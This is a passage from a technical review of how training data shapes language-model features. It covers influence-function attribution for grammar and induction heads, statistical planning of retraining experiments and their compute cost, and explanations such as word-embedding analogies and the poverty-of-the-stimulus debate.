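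Removing direct evidence lowered accuracy less than removing the same number of high-scoring indirect sentences in all five phenomena that allowed a comparison. But the comparison favours the indirect sentences, because Dai and colleagues chose them for their scores and chose the direct ones at random. In four of the five cases, much of the direct evidence also stayed in the text. Where they removed 87% of it, accuracy fell by 7.4 points relative to matched random removal, compared with 12.3 points for the indirect sentences.

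The rankings suggest that direct evidence is more useful per sentence. Sentences like "There aren't many lights" make up 1.2% of the corpus, but 90% of the 100 highest-ranked sentences for their phenomenon and 15% of the top 60,000. A fairer test would remove the highest-scoring direct sentences.

Lost knowledge doesn't explain the largest drops. A model with no preference between "It's herself who Karen criticized" and "It's herself who criticized Karen" would pass about half the pairs, but the retrained models passed only 6%, so they had come to strongly prefer the ungrammatical order. Removing the sentences that most support one answer leaves those that support the other, which can reverse a weak preference even if the model never learned a rule. Dai and colleagues raise a similar concern about phenomena the models had barely learned, and the drops were generally larger where original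 accuracy was lower. Since the scored pairs and the test pairs come from the same templates, the removed sentences may support the wording of those templates more than the grammar behind them.

Dai and colleagues also left direct evidence in the training text when they removed the indirect sentences, so their experiment identifies sentences that support a preference when direct evidence is present. Models trained without direct evidence might rely on different sentences, or rely more heavily on the same ones, as Misra and Mahowald found for the relatives of "a beautiful five days". Repeating the scoring and retraining on the filtered corpora would test this.

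### What the high-scoring sentences have in common

One test checks whether a model prefers "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" to the same sentence with "herself". The training sentence "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" had a high influence score for all five models. The filter doesn't remove it because it has no relative clause like "who left Victoria", but "themselves" still has to agree with a plural subject when another noun comes between them.

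To measure such similarities, Dai and colleagues split each filter into its structural conditions and counted how many a sentence met. In the 11 phenomena where this count could vary usefully, the share of conditions met by the indirect sentences was 1.3 to 62 times the share met by the matched random ones, with a median of 4.7 times. However, some of these conditions are close to word searches. The single structural condition for "Only Bill would ever complain" is that the sentence contains "only". Overall vocabulary similarity was just 15% to 33% higher than in the random group, but that measure could easily miss the importance of one small word.

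Phenomena in the same grammatical category also shared more of their high-scoring sentences (11.7% on average) than phenomena in different categories did (5.8%). Grouping the phenomena by this overlap alone recovered three of the five categories that contain more than one phenomenon, including subject–verb agreement.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find evidence that researchers already know about. They compared models trained on full and filtered text to select test items that the model learned only when its training text included the relevant sentences. They then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the construction. The best method reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", which a simple keyword search found every time.

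Most of the other high-scoring sentences had something relevant in common with the test sentence, such as a negation without the "any" or "ever" that it licenses. Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain without these sentences, so their effect is less certain than that of the groups Dai and colleagues removed. The scores were less useful for facts like Paris being the capital of France. In models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both.

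### Scoring data by its effect on one attention head

An influence function can also measure how training data affects one part of a network. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) defined f as the behaviour of one attention head and computed the gradients and H over that head's weights only. For an induction head, f was how strongly the head's output promoted the correct next token in repeated random sequences. This version of the score leaves out indirect effects, such as when data helps an induction head by strengthening the previous-token head it depends on.

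They trained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million weights. Scoring all the training data would have taken too much compute, so they scored only the data from a window around the steep rise in the head's prefix-matching score. For the smallest model, the window was steps 1,000 to 1,999, which covered 1,024,000 text sequences. They then retrained the models. In deletion runs, they prevented the highest-scoring sequences, up to a tenth of those in the window, from changing the weights. In duplication runs, they inserted extra copies, which for the smallest model meant 100,000 sequences at step 900.

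Deletion delayed or weakened the head, and duplication made it form sooner. Deleting or duplicating the same number of random sequences had little effect. The results for previous-token heads were similar.

The highest-scoring sequences were full of repetition. They included XML files, LaTeX source, program code, database rows and a meaningless string that repeated the same four letters. Duplicating a control set with similar short repeated phrases, subject matter and predictability had a smaller effect than duplicating these sequences, so short repeated phrases don't fully explain the effect. Sequences chosen for one induction head also affected the others.

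Chen and colleagues then had a language model extract about 900 patterns from the top sequences and write programs to generate new text from them. Adding this text raised the head's score at the end of the window by 10% to 16% in the four models. In the largest model, text based on the smallest model's data raised the score by 9.8%, compared with 2.6% for text based on the largest model's own data.

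The models' in-context learning scores rose and fell with their induction heads, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that the heads cause in-context learning. But the HAPAX experiments suggest that a sudden improvement in such scores mostly reflects copying, so the finding may not apply to tasks whose answers aren't in the input.

### Later formation, similar final strength

Models trained without the top sequences formed their induction heads later, but after the window they eventually reached about the same scores as models trained with extra copies. Chen and colleagues conclude that these sequences control how quickly the heads form, while the training data as a whole determines whether they form.

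The deletion runs support the claim about speed more strongly than the claim about the final outcome. They left at least 90% of the sequences in the window untouched, and after the window the models went back to training on XML and LaTeX as usual, so the late heads may have formed from the same kind of data.

Chen and colleagues also report that the head's score kept rising when they masked a random 95% of the sequences in the window. The models therefore didn't need most of the individual sequences, but they may still have needed repetition, because the remaining 5% contained its normal share of repetitive text.

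In larger models, one head's score also may not reflect the whole network. In the 160-million-weight model, one induction head's score fell by 0.26 while other heads grew stronger. In the smallest model, no head changed by more than about 0.1. Researchers who tracked only one head could mistake a shift of induction to other heads for a loss of induction in the network.

Chen and colleagues found that high-scoring sequences were spread evenly over training, and that sequences from early, middle and late stages all helped when inserted into the same 100-step interval. They conclude that the signal for copying accumulates steadily. The even spread is weak evidence for this, because their algorithm scores all the sequences with one set of weights. If the data is in random order, as it usually is in language-model training, high-scoring sequences would be spread evenly whether or not timing matters.

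In other experiments, timing did matter. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small network to learn the properties of animals and plants. The example "dog" helped with "sparrow" while the network was learning to separate animals from plants, then hurt while it was learning to separate mammals from birds. Briefly withholding an example did the most damage when its estimated influence peaked. In language models, the influence of repeated patterns also changed abruptly at known stages of training.

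### What "necessary" can mean

Chen and colleagues call the top sequences necessary because removing them suppresses or delays the head. Whether that word fits depends on when researchers measure the head. Suppose an induction head reaches half its final strength at step 1,500 in reference runs and at step 1,700 in altered runs. The removed sequences will look essential at step 1,600, but the difference may have vanished by step 3,000. A claim of necessity should therefore include a deadline, such as "necessary for the head to form within 1,600 steps".

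It also matters whether the claim concerns particular examples or a regularity that many examples share. No single XML file is necessary for an induction head, since a model can learn the same thing from many others. Repetition itself may still be necessary. When Aoyama and colleagues trained models from beginning to end on data in which too few tokens repeated reliably, the models formed no induction heads.

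Influence scores are better suited to questions about how quickly a network learns. A score estimates how the network would change from its current state if one example counted slightly more or less in training. It doesn't show whether other examples would later make up for the missing one. Grosse and colleagues warn that influence functions probably miss the formation of complex circuits for the related reason that they describe only small changes to the network's existing weights.

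The grammar experiment comes closer to testing the final outcome, because Dai and colleagues withheld their 60,000 sentences throughout training. After the models had gone through the remaining text 40 times, the median extra loss was still 12.4 points, so the effect was more than a short delay. Longer training might still have closed the gap. A comparable experiment on induction heads would withhold the most repetitive text throughout training and continue well past the point where the heads normally stop growing stronger.

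## How many training runs are needed and what they cost

The retraining in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* took 275 runs and about 5,700 hours on H100 processors, although each model had only 67 million weights. Many of the other experiments used three to five runs per condition, and the detailed HAPAX scores come from a single pair of runs. Whether so few runs are enough depends on how much networks trained on the same data differ.

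### Why the same data produces different networks

Two runs with different seeds usually differ in their starting weights and batch order. Each update builds on the ones before it, so early differences tend to grow. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, confirmed an earlier finding that changing a single bit in the starting weights can make two networks' predictions differ as much as changing the seed does, although this depended on how long training lasted.

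Varying both the starting weights and the data order produces little more variation than varying either one alone. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five runs of a 300-million-weight model for each option. The standard deviation of the final prediction error was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources contributed independently, the standard deviation with both would have been about 0.0105. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but the results are consistent with either source alone producing most of the variation.

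*PolyPythias* has ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. Average accuracy was usually similar across seeds, but the models often disagreed about individual questions. Cohen's κ measures this disagreement:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The κ value settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree on 25% of four-option questions by chance, this means they choose the same option about 62.5% of the time.

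Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, with spikes in their training error and sudden drops in their scores. A researcher who trained only one reference run would have had a one-in-five chance of getting an outlier. The outliers' weights looked unusual long before their scores fell, but predicting the final scores reliably took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so stopping bad runs early would save little compute.

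Results also vary between training runs of larger models. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained models with a billion weights on 100 billion tokens. For some datasets, the standard deviation between runs was up to 2 percentage points on most tests. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in accuracy between seeds at a similar scale, even when every model trained on the data in the same order.

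### More test items or more runs

The average score in one condition is uncertain for several reasons:

variance of the average = V_runs / R + V_items / I + V_rest / (R × I)

R is the number of runs and I is the number of test items. V_runs is the real variance between runs, V_items is the variance from differences in item difficulty, and V_rest is the remaining variance specific to each combination of run and item. Adding items reduces the second and third terms but not the first.

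Suppose that accuracy averages 80% across training runs, with a true standard deviation of 3 points between runs. With 1,000 test items, a single run's score has a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. With 100,000 items, it is still 3.0. Averaging four runs on the original 1,000 items brings it below 2. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports variation between fine-tuning runs that was about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-item test.

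In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT 25 times and estimated the uncertainty due to both the choice of seeds and the choice of test items. They repeatedly resampled the seeds and the test items with replacement, recalculating the average each time. The spread of these averages gives a confidence interval, which tends to be too narrow with only five seeds.

More test items are sometimes the right remedy, however. Jordan trained 60,000 image classifiers with the same settings, and their accuracy ranged over 1.4 points. But the quarter of the networks that did best on one half of the test pictures beat the average by only 0.02 points on the other half. Nearly all the variation came from the choice of test pictures. Real differences between runs appeared when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data. This is usually the case in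 controlled-rearing experiments, because researchers test the altered networks on what they removed from training.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same BERT model 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences, but their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2% when the test was whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor".

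### Abilities that split the runs into two groups

Scores like these aren't always spread evenly around an average. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), some of McCoy and colleagues' models used grammar, while the others mostly compared which words the two sentences contained.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied such splits with 80 seeds per condition. In one experiment, small transformers learned to turn statements into questions. All the training questions fitted both a correct rule based on grammatical structure and a wrong one based on word order. When 10% of the other training sentences favoured the correct rule, some runs scored 0% on questions that tell the rules apart, and others scored 80% to 100%. Even when all of those sentences favoured the correct rule,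 some runs learned the wrong one. The split also appeared in the models' prediction error, so it wasn't an artefact of marking answers right or wrong.

An average of 80% could mean that every run scores 80%, or that four runs in five learn the rule and the fifth doesn't. In the second case, small experiments are misleading. If researchers train two groups of three runs on identical data, the groups' averages will differ by 33 points or more 58% of the time. To detect a fall in the share of successful runs from 80% to 60%, they would need about 80 runs per group.

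Small models can make this problem worse. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested the ten Pythia seeds on continuing a repeated string. At the smaller sizes, some seeds never learned to do it, while all ten did at 160 and 410 million weights. The ability appeared suddenly, at a different point in each run, when the model acquired the attention patterns it needed. A small model may therefore need more seeds than a large one. But small models can also fail to show a split that appears in larger ones. In Zhao and colleagues' question task, the two groups appeared only in models with more than three layers, while three-layer models formed a single group around 70%.

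### Calculating the number of runs

For scores that form a single group, a standard formula gives the number of runs:

runs per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

Here, s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the effect to be detected. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For a 2-point effect and a 3-point standard deviation, the formula gives 35.3, so each group needs 36 runs.

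If each altered run shares a seed with a reference run, researchers can analyse the differences within pairs. When the two scores in a pair have a correlation of r, the formula becomes

pairs = 2 × (1 − r) × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

With r = 0.8, the result is 7.1, which rounds up to 8 pairs. Both formulas treat s as known, although researchers normally have to estimate it from the same few runs. Correcting for this raises the requirement to 37 runs per group or 10 pairs.

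Large effects need far fewer runs. Patil and colleagues used five independent runs per group, which is enough to detect a difference of about 6 points when the spread is 3 points. The 29-point drop on "only Bill would ever complain" is well above that, but many of their smaller differences are not.

The spread depends heavily on the test. The table applies the first formula to a 2-point effect, using the five reference models from *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*

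| Example from the test | Spread between runs | Runs per group |
|---|---|---|
| Tara thinks that she / herself sounded like Wayne | 0.8 points | 3 |
| A sketch of lights doesn't / don't appear | 1.7 | 12 |
| Only / Even Bill would ever complain | 3.2 | 41 |
| No man has revealed more than / at least 5 forks | 4.8 | 91 |
| It's herself who Karen criticized / criticized Karen | 8.7 | 298 |

These figures are only for planning. A standard deviation estimated from five runs could easily be half or twice the true value, which would change the number of runs needed by a factor of four. The finding that results vary most across seeds on constructions that models learn poorly is probably more reliable, because *From Parallels to Divergence* also reports it.

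### Do runs with a shared seed stay alike?

The saving from pairs depends on the correlation of 0.8, and the sensitivity to a single bit gives reason to doubt it. The published spreads in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* make a rough check possible. Its pairs share their starting weights and data order, but one model trains without the high-scoring sentences and the other without a matched random group. The correlation follows from the spread in each condition (s₁ and s₂) and the spread of the differences within pairs (s_diff):

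r = (s₁² + s₂² − s_diff²) / (2 × s₁ × s₂)

For sentences like "Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer", the three spreads are 1.4, 1.9 and 2.3 points, so r is about 0.05. The median r over the 15 phenomena is also about 0.05, with values from −0.73 to about 1. Each value is unreliable alone because it comes from only five pairs, but a true correlation of 0.8 would have produced much higher values overall. With r at 0.05, detecting a 2-point effect with a 3-point spread takes 34 pairs, barely fewer than the 36 runs per group needed with independent runs. The correlation is probably low partly because deleting a sentence moves later ones into different batches, so the two runs in a pair diverge almost immediately.

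Pairs may stay closer under other alterations. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained models with three billion weights on an artificial bracket language before ordinary text. For three seeds, the average scores without this first stage were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and adding it raised them by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The paired scores have a correlation of about 0.9, though three pairs of rounded numbers are very weak evidence. Sharing seeds requires no extra training runs, but researchers should measure the correlation in a pilot study before relying on it to reduce the number of runs.

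### Why five pairs may be too few

A **sign-flip test** doesn't assume that the differences within pairs follow a bell curve. If an alteration has no effect, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. With five pairs, there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to assign the signs. The one-sided p-value is the share of these assignments whose average is at least as large as the one observed. The original assignment always counts, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/32, or about 0.031. The two-sided minimum is 2/32, or 0.0625, so a two-sided test at the 5% level needs at least six pairs, however large the effect.

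*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* reports this one-sided minimum of 1/32. The researchers averaged the extra error over all 15 phenomena within each pair to get a single test. With 15 separate, independent tests and an alteration that had no effect, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would have been 54%. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, giving a threshold of 0.0033. A one-sided sign-flip test needs nine pairs to get below that.

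Searching for changed features is much harder. With a dictionary of 16,000 features and no real effect, tests at the 5% level would flag about 800 of them. Correcting for that many tests would require 19 pairs of runs. It is usually cheaper to pick a few promising features from one set of runs and test only those on new runs. For ten chosen features, eight new pairs could be enough if the effect has the same direction in all eight.

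### What a run costs

Training takes roughly

operations = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to make a prediction and four more to compute the update. The table assumes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per processor, a good rate for an H100. The last two columns give the cost of the 2-point experiment, first with 36 independent runs per group and then with 10 pairs, which would be enough if the correlation were 0.8.

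| Model and training text | One run | 72 runs | 10 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million weights, 1 billion tokens | 25 minutes | 30 hours | 8 hours |
| 1 billion weights, 40 billion tokens | 167 hours | 12,000 hours | 3,300 hours |
| 7 billion weights, 2 trillion tokens | 58,000 hours | 4.2 million hours | 1.2 million hours |

Adding a third group with matched random removal increases the cost by half. Runs can also take much longer than the formula predicts. For the 67-million-weight models in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, the formula predicts less than an hour, but the median run took 23 hours. The models trained on batches of only 32 sentences, which probably left most of the processor idle. Timing a few hundred steps gives a better estimate.

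### Cheaper designs

Influence scores are useful as a first pass because they take much less computation than retraining. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, computing them took 190 hours, about a thirtieth of the time retraining took, and used a less powerful type of processor.

Researchers can also branch several runs from one checkpoint. Suppose a billion-weight model trains normally for 30 billion tokens, and 20 copies then continue for 10 billion tokens each, half of them on altered data. This takes about 960 hours instead of 3,300. But branching, like the experiment on parallel structures, continues training an existing model, so it can't show whether an ability would have formed without the evidence. The copies also share most of their history, so they differ less than independent runs do. Branching from several separately trained models would restore some of the variation.

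Zhao and colleagues used an extreme form of branching. They took finished models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, randomized the last attention layer and the output layer, and continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. This gave them 80 runs per mixture with a small fraction of the compute needed for full training. When 10% of the data was multiple-choice questions, the smaller model's runs split into two groups, one scoring near 0% and the other 25% or more, while the larger model's runs all scored around 25% or better. The design is useful for studying random variation, but the lower layers keep everything they learned from the original data.

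If researchers know when a feature forms, they can also alter the data for only that part of training. In *PolyPythias*, information about parts of speech, sentence structure and other linguistic properties became much easier for probes to read between steps 1,000 and 10,000. An experiment could start from the step-1,000 checkpoint and stop at step 10,000, which takes about 6% of a full run. It would miss any learning before step 1,000 and any recovery after step 10,000, such as the recovery of the delayed induction heads in the data attribution experiments.

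Public model suites provide finished training runs for free. *PolyPythias* includes 154 checkpoints per run and the data in the order each seed used, so researchers could use its runs as the unaltered comparison and train only the altered models, as long as they used the same code and settings. At 160 million weights, the suite also has extra runs that vary only the data order or only the starting weights.

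Magnusson and colleagues released models trained on 25 datasets, with three full training runs per dataset, using different seeds, at a billion weights. Some of these are deprivation experiments, because the researchers removed all the code, the code and mathematics, or the text from Reddit from one large collection. The whole suite took about 820,000 H100-hours. However, users can't choose the alterations, which are very broad, and none of the 25 datasets was made by removing a matched amount of text at random.

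### Whether small-model results carry over

Using smaller models saves the most computation, since training a model with a tenth of the weights on a tenth of the tokens takes about a hundredth as much. But the effect may change with model size. Magnusson and colleagues measured how often small models rank two datasets in the same order as models with a billion weights. When datasets were ranked by average score on ten multiple-choice tests, models with 150 million weights got about 80% of the comparisons right, while guessing would get 50%. Eight methods of extrapolating from several model sizes did no better for the same amount of computation.

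Some of the errors come from noise and others from real crossovers, where one dataset is better for small models and the other for large ones. Magnusson and colleagues found it difficult to tell these apart. They also tested which of two whole datasets is better, and whole datasets often differ more than a dataset does from a copy with one construction removed. Their result gives little information about the size of an effect. Small models are more useful when they are scored by the probability they give to the correct answer. On several tests, this measure in tiny models predicted more than 80% of the comparisons with 0.01% of the computation. Their accuracy scores would often have been near chance.

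Other evidence suggests that transfer depends on what researchers measure. The time at which induction heads form followed the same law from 50 million to 7 billion weights, and Aoyama and colleagues found little variation between three seeds in the six settings they repeated. Results from the bracket-language experiment were less consistent. At three billion weights, the benefit on general tests was stable, but the effect on the grammar test BLiMP ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points over three seeds, and its direction also varied across model sizes and text mixtures. A small model trained once could have shown either better or worse grammar.

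In *PolyPythias*, probe results changed during training in very similar ways across model sizes, with average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because any two curves that rise early and then level off will correlate strongly. The models were also trained on unaltered data, and altering the data could still affect small and large models differently.

A sensible compromise is to estimate the effect with many small models and check it with a few larger ones. For example, 36 runs per group at 100 million weights and three pairs at a billion weights would take about 1,030 hours by the formula, nearly all for the larger models. Three pairs can't give a one-sided sign-flip p-value below 1/8, so they couldn't establish the effect alone. But if the small models lost 20 points and none of the larger ones lost more than 2, researchers would have good reason not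 to apply the small-model result to larger networks.

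## Explaining a feature that appears although its evidence was withheld

Suppose researchers filter out all the direct evidence they can find for a feature and train enough networks to trust the result, and the feature still forms. There are four main explanations:

- The filter missed some direct evidence, and the networks learned from the leakage.
- The networks learned the feature from indirect evidence in related examples.
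- The architecture or the learning rule is biased toward the feature, so networks prefer it with little or no evidence.
- The networks don't have the feature and pass the test in some other way.

Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, a network with a mild bias toward a feature might need only a few hundred related examples to learn it, while an unbiased network would need thousands.

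### Six tests

Auditing the filter for evidence it missed takes the least compute, because it requires no training. The next step is to also remove related examples suspected of teaching the feature, and to compare the result with a control in which a matched random sample is removed instead. Misra and Mahowald used this approach to trace part of their models' success with "a beautiful five days" to phrases like "a few days". If the feature still appears after the related examples are removed, the researchers may have suspected the wrong ones.

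They can then vary the dose with add-back runs. If leakage explains the result, the curve should rise steeply at the low end.

An untrained network shows which features the architecture and random weights produce without training, such as the face-selective units that Baek and colleagues found. It also shows when a network can pass a test without learning anything.

Training a different architecture on the same data shows whether the data is enough to produce the feature in that architecture too. Recurrent networks, for example, never learned to use the context in Chan and colleagues' image sequences.

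The last test is to train on data with the opposite regularity. For agreement, researchers could make every verb agree with the nearest noun, as in "A sketch of lights don't appear". A network biased toward making verbs agree with their subjects should need more examples to learn this rule than the normal one.

| Test | Leakage predicts | Indirect evidence predicts | Bias predicts | An easy test predicts |
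|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit the filter | Direct evidence remains | The feature forms even if none remains | The feature forms even if none remains | The score is high even if none remains |
| Remove relatives too | Little change | A weaker feature | Little change | Little change |
| Vary the dose | A steep rise at low doses | A strong feature at zero | A strong feature at zero | A high score at zero |
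| Test an untrained network | No feature | No feature | Perhaps the feature already | Perhaps a high score already |
| Change the architecture | The feature in any learner that can use the leaked cases | The feature in any learner that can use the relatives | The feature in some architectures only | High scores in most architectures |
| Train on the opposite regularity | Equally easy learning | Equally easy learning | Slower or weaker learning | A high score on the original test even so |

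No single test can show whether the feature comes from related examples or from a bias in the network, because most results have more than one possible explanation. Removing related examples can weaken a feature that depends mainly on a bias, if the bias needs some examples to take effect. An untrained network may lack a feature but still have a strong bias toward learning it. Changing the architecture affects both which rules the network tends to learn and how efficiently it learns from any evidence. Training on the opposite regularity adds evidence against the feature, so it tests whether a bias can withstand that evidence, not whether the bias could produce the feature alone.

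### Kings, queens and capitals

Word embeddings are a good example because researchers have both retrained them on filtered text and explained the result mathematically. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, which a simple network learns by predicting words from their neighbours. If we take the list for "king", subtract the list for "man" and add the list for "woman", the nearest word is often "queen". The network might have learned this from sentences that mention kings and queens together.

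Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, tested this guess on 26 relations, using about 106 million sentences of web text. For each relation, they deleted every sentence that contained one of its pairs, such as Lisbon and Portugal, and trained new embeddings. In another version, they replaced each deleted sentence with two new ones, each containing one word of the pair, so that both words stayed about as common as before. A stricter filter deleted every sentence that contained any two words from the relation's vocabulary. The table shows how often the nearest word was the correct answer.

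| Relation | Original text | Pairs deleted | Pairs replaced | Strict deletion | Strict replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries and capitals (world) | 49.4% | 31.3% | 32.7% | 30.1% | 33.6% |
| Male and female family words | 91.1% | 85.0% | 82.0% | 69.8% | 72.9% |
| Countries and nationalities | 86.4% | 80.2% | 81.7% | 81.3% | 83.1% |
| People and occupations | 45.1% | 41.8% | 42.1% | 12.0% | 34.9% |
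| Average of 6 relations in one test set | 51.9% | 43.7% | 43.9% | 41.2% | 42.7% |
| Average of 20 relations in another | 18.3% | 16.2% | 16.4% | 13.3% | 16.0% |

Strict deletion seems to make the embeddings much worse at representing occupations. The replacement runs, which served as a control, recovered about two thirds of that loss, so most of the damage came from having fewer sentences about each person.

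Chiang and colleagues conclude that sentences containing both words are not the main source of the analogies. Leakage is an unlikely explanation, since a filter that searches for exact words misses very few of them. However, the filter leaves in "Lisbon, the Portuguese capital", which doesn't contain the word "Portugal" but which many people would count as direct evidence.

A more serious possibility is that the test is easy. Chiang and colleagues cite a 2016 finding by Linzen that choosing a near neighbour scores competitively on one of these test sets. "Queen" is already close to "king", and the scoring rules exclude the three words in the question, so an embedding can often succeed without representing the relation. An error by the embeddings trained without capital–country sentences suggests that this matters. For the word that relates to Spain as Canberra relates to Australia, they ranked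 Barcelona and Valencia highest and Madrid fifth. They still represented large Spanish cities but had partly lost the information about which is the capital.

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, offer a statistical explanation of why so much survives. They treat each word as a list of d yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, and assume that each attribute affects a word's company independently:

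log [P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j))] = sum over the d attributes of a term that depends on words i and j

P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities. Because the terms are added together, changing "male" to "female" shifts a word's embedding by the same amount whether or not the word is royal, which produces the analogy.

Eight attributes give 256 possible words, so a table of all pairs has 65,536 entries. Deleting every pair that differs only in gender changes 256 entries, one for each word. The gender direction depends on each word's relation to all 256 words, so losing one of those relations hardly changes it. Korchinski and colleagues show that the disturbance from the deletion is at most of order √256 = 16, while the main patterns have a strength of order 256.

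The theory also predicts when the analogies should fail. An embedding with few dimensions keeps only the strongest patterns, but one with many dimensions also reproduces weak ones, including the noise that the deletions introduced. Deleting pairs from a table of Wikipedia statistics reduced accuracy very little in embeddings with a moderate number of dimensions, but accuracy broke down in those with many.

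### The circle of months

The months show the same effect more clearly. In embeddings and in large language models, the twelve months lie roughly on a circle in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace this to a regularity in text: how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. They measure this for each pair of words with

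M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / (½ × (P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)))

M is 0 if two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and −2 if they never do. When M depends only on the gap between months, the main patterns in the table of M values are waves that repeat once a year. The two strongest give month t the coordinates cos(2πt/12) and sin(2πt/12), so the months lie on a circle. Faster waves bend the circle into a saddle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries and derives the circle of fifths in embeddings of musical chords.

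Karkada and colleagues then removed the direct evidence by setting M to 0 for every pair of months. This changed 144 of the 625 million entries in a table for 25,000 words of Wikipedia. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle in the right order. (They left out "May" when finding the circle, because it is also a verb.)

To find the source, they built embeddings from a tiny table containing only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with no information about which months occur together, and recovered the correct order. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months had no clear order. Words like "ski" occur more often near "December" than near "August", and each one gives a little information about where a month belongs. In their proof, the strength of the yearly pattern grows with the number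 of seasonal words, while the number of deleted entries stays at 144.

Most of the rival explanations fail here. The researchers edited the table directly, so the withheld evidence could not leak in. The learning method was the same for seasonal words and number words, so its bias alone can't produce the circle. The months are very unlikely to have fallen into the right order by chance, since twelve months can be arranged around a ring in almost 20 million ways. That leaves indirect evidence from seasonal words, although the experiment shows only that these words are enough to produce the circle. To find out whether the full embeddings need them, researchers would have to neutralize the seasonal words in the large table too.

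The deletion also differs from filtering text, because Karkada and colleagues set M for pairs of months to the neutral value. If researchers instead deleted every sentence that mentions two months, M for those pairs would fall to about −2, which is evidence that months appear together less often than chance. The analogies mostly survived real deletions of this kind, so the circle probably would too. Karkada and colleagues found the circle in the language model Gemma 2, but they did not retrain a language model without the sentences.

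### The poverty of the stimulus

Linguists were arguing over a similar problem long before language models existed. English-speaking children learn to say "Is the boy who is smiling happy?" A child who had heard only simple questions could instead have learned the rule "move the first 'is' to the front", which gives "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" The argument from the **poverty of the stimulus** holds that children hear too little evidence to choose the right rule, yet all of them choose it, so something in the child must favour it. Noam Chomsky proposed an innate language faculty, universal grammar, which limits the languages a child will consider.

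We can test the middle step of this argument by training a network. If a network with no built-in grammar learns the rule from text that resembles a child's input but lacks direct evidence for the rule, then that input contains enough information for at least one learner without universal grammar. Landauer and Dumais reasoned this way in 1997, according to Millière, when they claimed that a statistical method much like the word embeddings above was an existence proof against nativist accounts of vocabulary learning.

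But one such learner doesn't show that children learn in the same way. Children may have an innate grammar even if they could in principle learn without one. Networks also start with biases, since engineers chose their design partly because it works well on language. And they usually need much more text than children need speech. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) treats the speed of infants' learning as the central fact that any model has to explain, and on this point the evidence favours the critics. Even the models in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* improved more slowly than children do.

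A network's failure to learn a feature is even weaker evidence, because the network could be a poor learner just as easily as the input could be too poor.

### Languages that no people speak

Critics also object that networks would learn anything. In 2023, Chomsky and two coauthors wrote that language models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible", meaning that they would learn humanly impossible languages as easily as English. If so, their success with English would be weak evidence about human learning.

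Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested this claim by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on English and on altered versions of it, using five seeds for each. Some versions shuffled the tokens of each sentence, either at random or in a fixed order for each sentence length. Others reversed all or part of each sentence. In a third group, a marker for singular or plural came four words or tokens after the verb instead of right after it.

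English was generally the easiest to learn and random shuffling the hardest. But the difficulty of random shuffling is poor evidence of a bias, because it makes text less predictable for every possible learner. Ten different tokens can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, so shuffling them randomly can add as much as 21.8 bits to the sentence, enough to multiply perplexity by about 4.5. Reversal and fixed shuffles are better tests because anyone who knows the rule can undo them, so an ideal learner with enough data would predict the altered text as well as the original.

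The models had much more trouble with fixed shuffles than with reversal. Kallini and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward **information locality**, the tendency for words that help predict one another to appear close together. Shuffling separates neighbouring words that reversal would keep together.

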